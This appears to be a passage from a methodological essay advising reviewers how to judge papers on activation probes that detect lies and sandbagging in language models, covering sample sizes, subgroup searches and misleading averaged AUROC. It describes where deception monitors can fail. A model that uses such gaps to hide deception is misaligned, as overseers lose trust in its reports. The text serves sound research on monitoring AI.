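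Training a probe on the other ten may reduce its performance less than expected. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples. On MASK, using 340 honest examples instead of only as many as there were positives raised AUROC by an average of 0.055 across the five best types of probe. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra honest examples added only 0.007. So when lies are rare and honest replies are plentiful, it makes sense to train on all available honest replies and save most of the lies for testing.

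This advice has limits. In another experiment, the researchers trained probes to detect spam emails and also tested them on text messages, where the extra negatives raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. Spam is also a much simpler concept than sandbagging.

Some authors will want to use a language model to write more lies. In the spam experiment, doubling the positives with generated emails helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another. A reviewer can accept generated lies in the training data but should not count them as test examples, because 200 variations on ten lies still test the probe on only about ten.

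Authors may also estimate a subtype's result using data from other subtypes. *SureMap* (2024) proposes such a method, and found that giving every group the overall average worked best when data were extremely limited but did poorly on small groups. A rare subtype is a small group, so a reviewer should ask for its raw count beside any such estimate. If there are fewer than about ten lies, the authors can list each one with its score and the share of honest replies that scored higher. The subtype then stays in the table, marked "untested", and the claim excludes it.

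### When the subtypes are unknown

Researchers can search for groups of examples on which the probe does badly when their lies aren't labelled by type, or when they suspect there is such a group within a labelled subtype. When Bissoto and colleagues searched for such groups in medical images, they fitted their clusters on one part of the data and measured accuracy on another. Using the same examples for both steps can group together errors that occurred by chance and make them look like a real weakness.

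They also tested whether the search could find a known problem. They added hospital tags and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, each more often in images that showed the disease, and the classifier learned to rely on both. A breakdown by the lines alone missed the larger gap caused by the tags, but the clusters captured it without any information about either mark. Probe researchers could similarly train a probe that is known to fail on one subtype, such as denials of knowledge, and check whether their search finds the failure.

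A group found by a search is still only a hypothesis. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of images to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object detector failed, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected other images that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that kind of object. They found enough images to test 136 descriptions.

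| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot, a search algorithm | 49% |
| Domino, a search algorithm | 73% |
| All | 51% (70 of 136) |

Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms, which look for errors, pick out the failures within a category and leave out the successes. For example, a detector may miss some broccoli on pizza but find the rest.

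The remedy is to define the group in words and collect all the examples that fit, whether or not the model gets them right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes automatic searches as a way to suggest hypotheses and this process as a way to test them.

Suppose a search finds 12 missed lies that all concern drug doses. The authors would then collect 60 new lies about drug doses without looking at the probe's scores. If the probe catches 54 of them, the pattern was probably an accident of the search. If it catches 15, drug doses should have their own row in the results. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that there is no weak group, so authors should report how they searched and how many examples they had.

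### When authors report only a mean over datasets

A reader can learn little about the worst dataset from the mean AUROC. Since no AUROC can exceed 1, a mean of *m* over *n* datasets guarantees only that the lowest score is at least 1 − *n*(1 − *m*). With ten datasets, the lowest score could be 0.5 if the mean is 0.95, or 0 if the mean is 0.90.

A standard deviation helps somewhat, because it limits how far the lowest score can be from the mean. Natarajan and colleagues report a mean of 0.689 over ten datasets for their baseline probe, with a standard deviation of 0.165. No score in a set of ten can lie more than about three standard deviations from the mean, so the lowest had to be at least about 0.2. It was actually 0.374. A reviewer can ask for the separate scores, since authors already have them from calculating the mean.

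The reviewer should also ask whether the difference between two methods depends on a single dataset. Al Zami and colleagues report that their extended persona contrast averages 0.916 on new datasets, compared with 0.850 for the probe trained on five datasets at a time. Without the knowledge report dataset, the averages are 0.917 and 0.915. The researchers disclose this, but if a paper gave only the first pair of figures, the persona contrast would seem to be the better general method.

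A reviewer should also check whether any of the test sets were used to choose the probe. Natarajan and colleagues picked the probe with the best average on 50 examples from each of three test sets, and they left those examples out of the scoring. That is good practice, but the other seven sets are still a stricter test because the choice didn't involve any lies from them. A dataset may also contain several subtypes, so reporting a score for each dataset meets the first tier only if the authors also say what kinds of lie each one contains.

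If the separate scores are no longer available, the paper can still report the mean. It can then claim only "an average AUROC of 0.90 over these ten datasets", not that the probe detects any particular kind of deception.

### Would this block exploratory work?

Researchers could reasonably object that these demands would stop a small team from publishing an early result. Covering seven subtypes, with about 70 lies and 300 matched honest replies for each, would require labelling about 490 lies and 2,100 honest replies. A student testing a new kind of probe on one dataset could not fill in the table, and the field would lose ideas that might have worked after more development.

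But the evidence required depends on the claim. The student can fill in one row, leave the last three columns empty and claim only that the probe separates this dataset. This is publishable if the method is interesting. The reviewer would ask for a narrower claim instead of another six months of data collection, and should recommend rejection on these grounds only if the authors insist on the broader claim.

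*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* applies this approach to its own results. It treats the claim that its probe ignores content as unsupported because it had only five templates for harmless instructions, and it recommends at least 20 for future work.

A low score in one row can be a useful finding. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of their ten test sets, and nine of the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on held-out examples from the same set, so the baseline's poor scores on most of those sets don't mean that the activations lacked usable signal. Those low scores give other researchers a specific problem to work on, unlike the average of 0.689.

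The claim that a probe "separates four datasets of lies" will attract less attention than the claim that it "detects deception", so a team that words its abstract carefully may lose out to one that doesn't. A conference could fix this by applying the same rule to every probe paper, but a single reviewer can't.

Careful wording matters because others use these results in ways the authors didn't plan. For example, MASK measures how often models lie, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that other researchers have used it to evaluate deception detection and that the AI company xAI uses it in its risk management framework. A developer choosing a monitor may likewise rely on a probe paper's abstract without checking which lies the paper covered.
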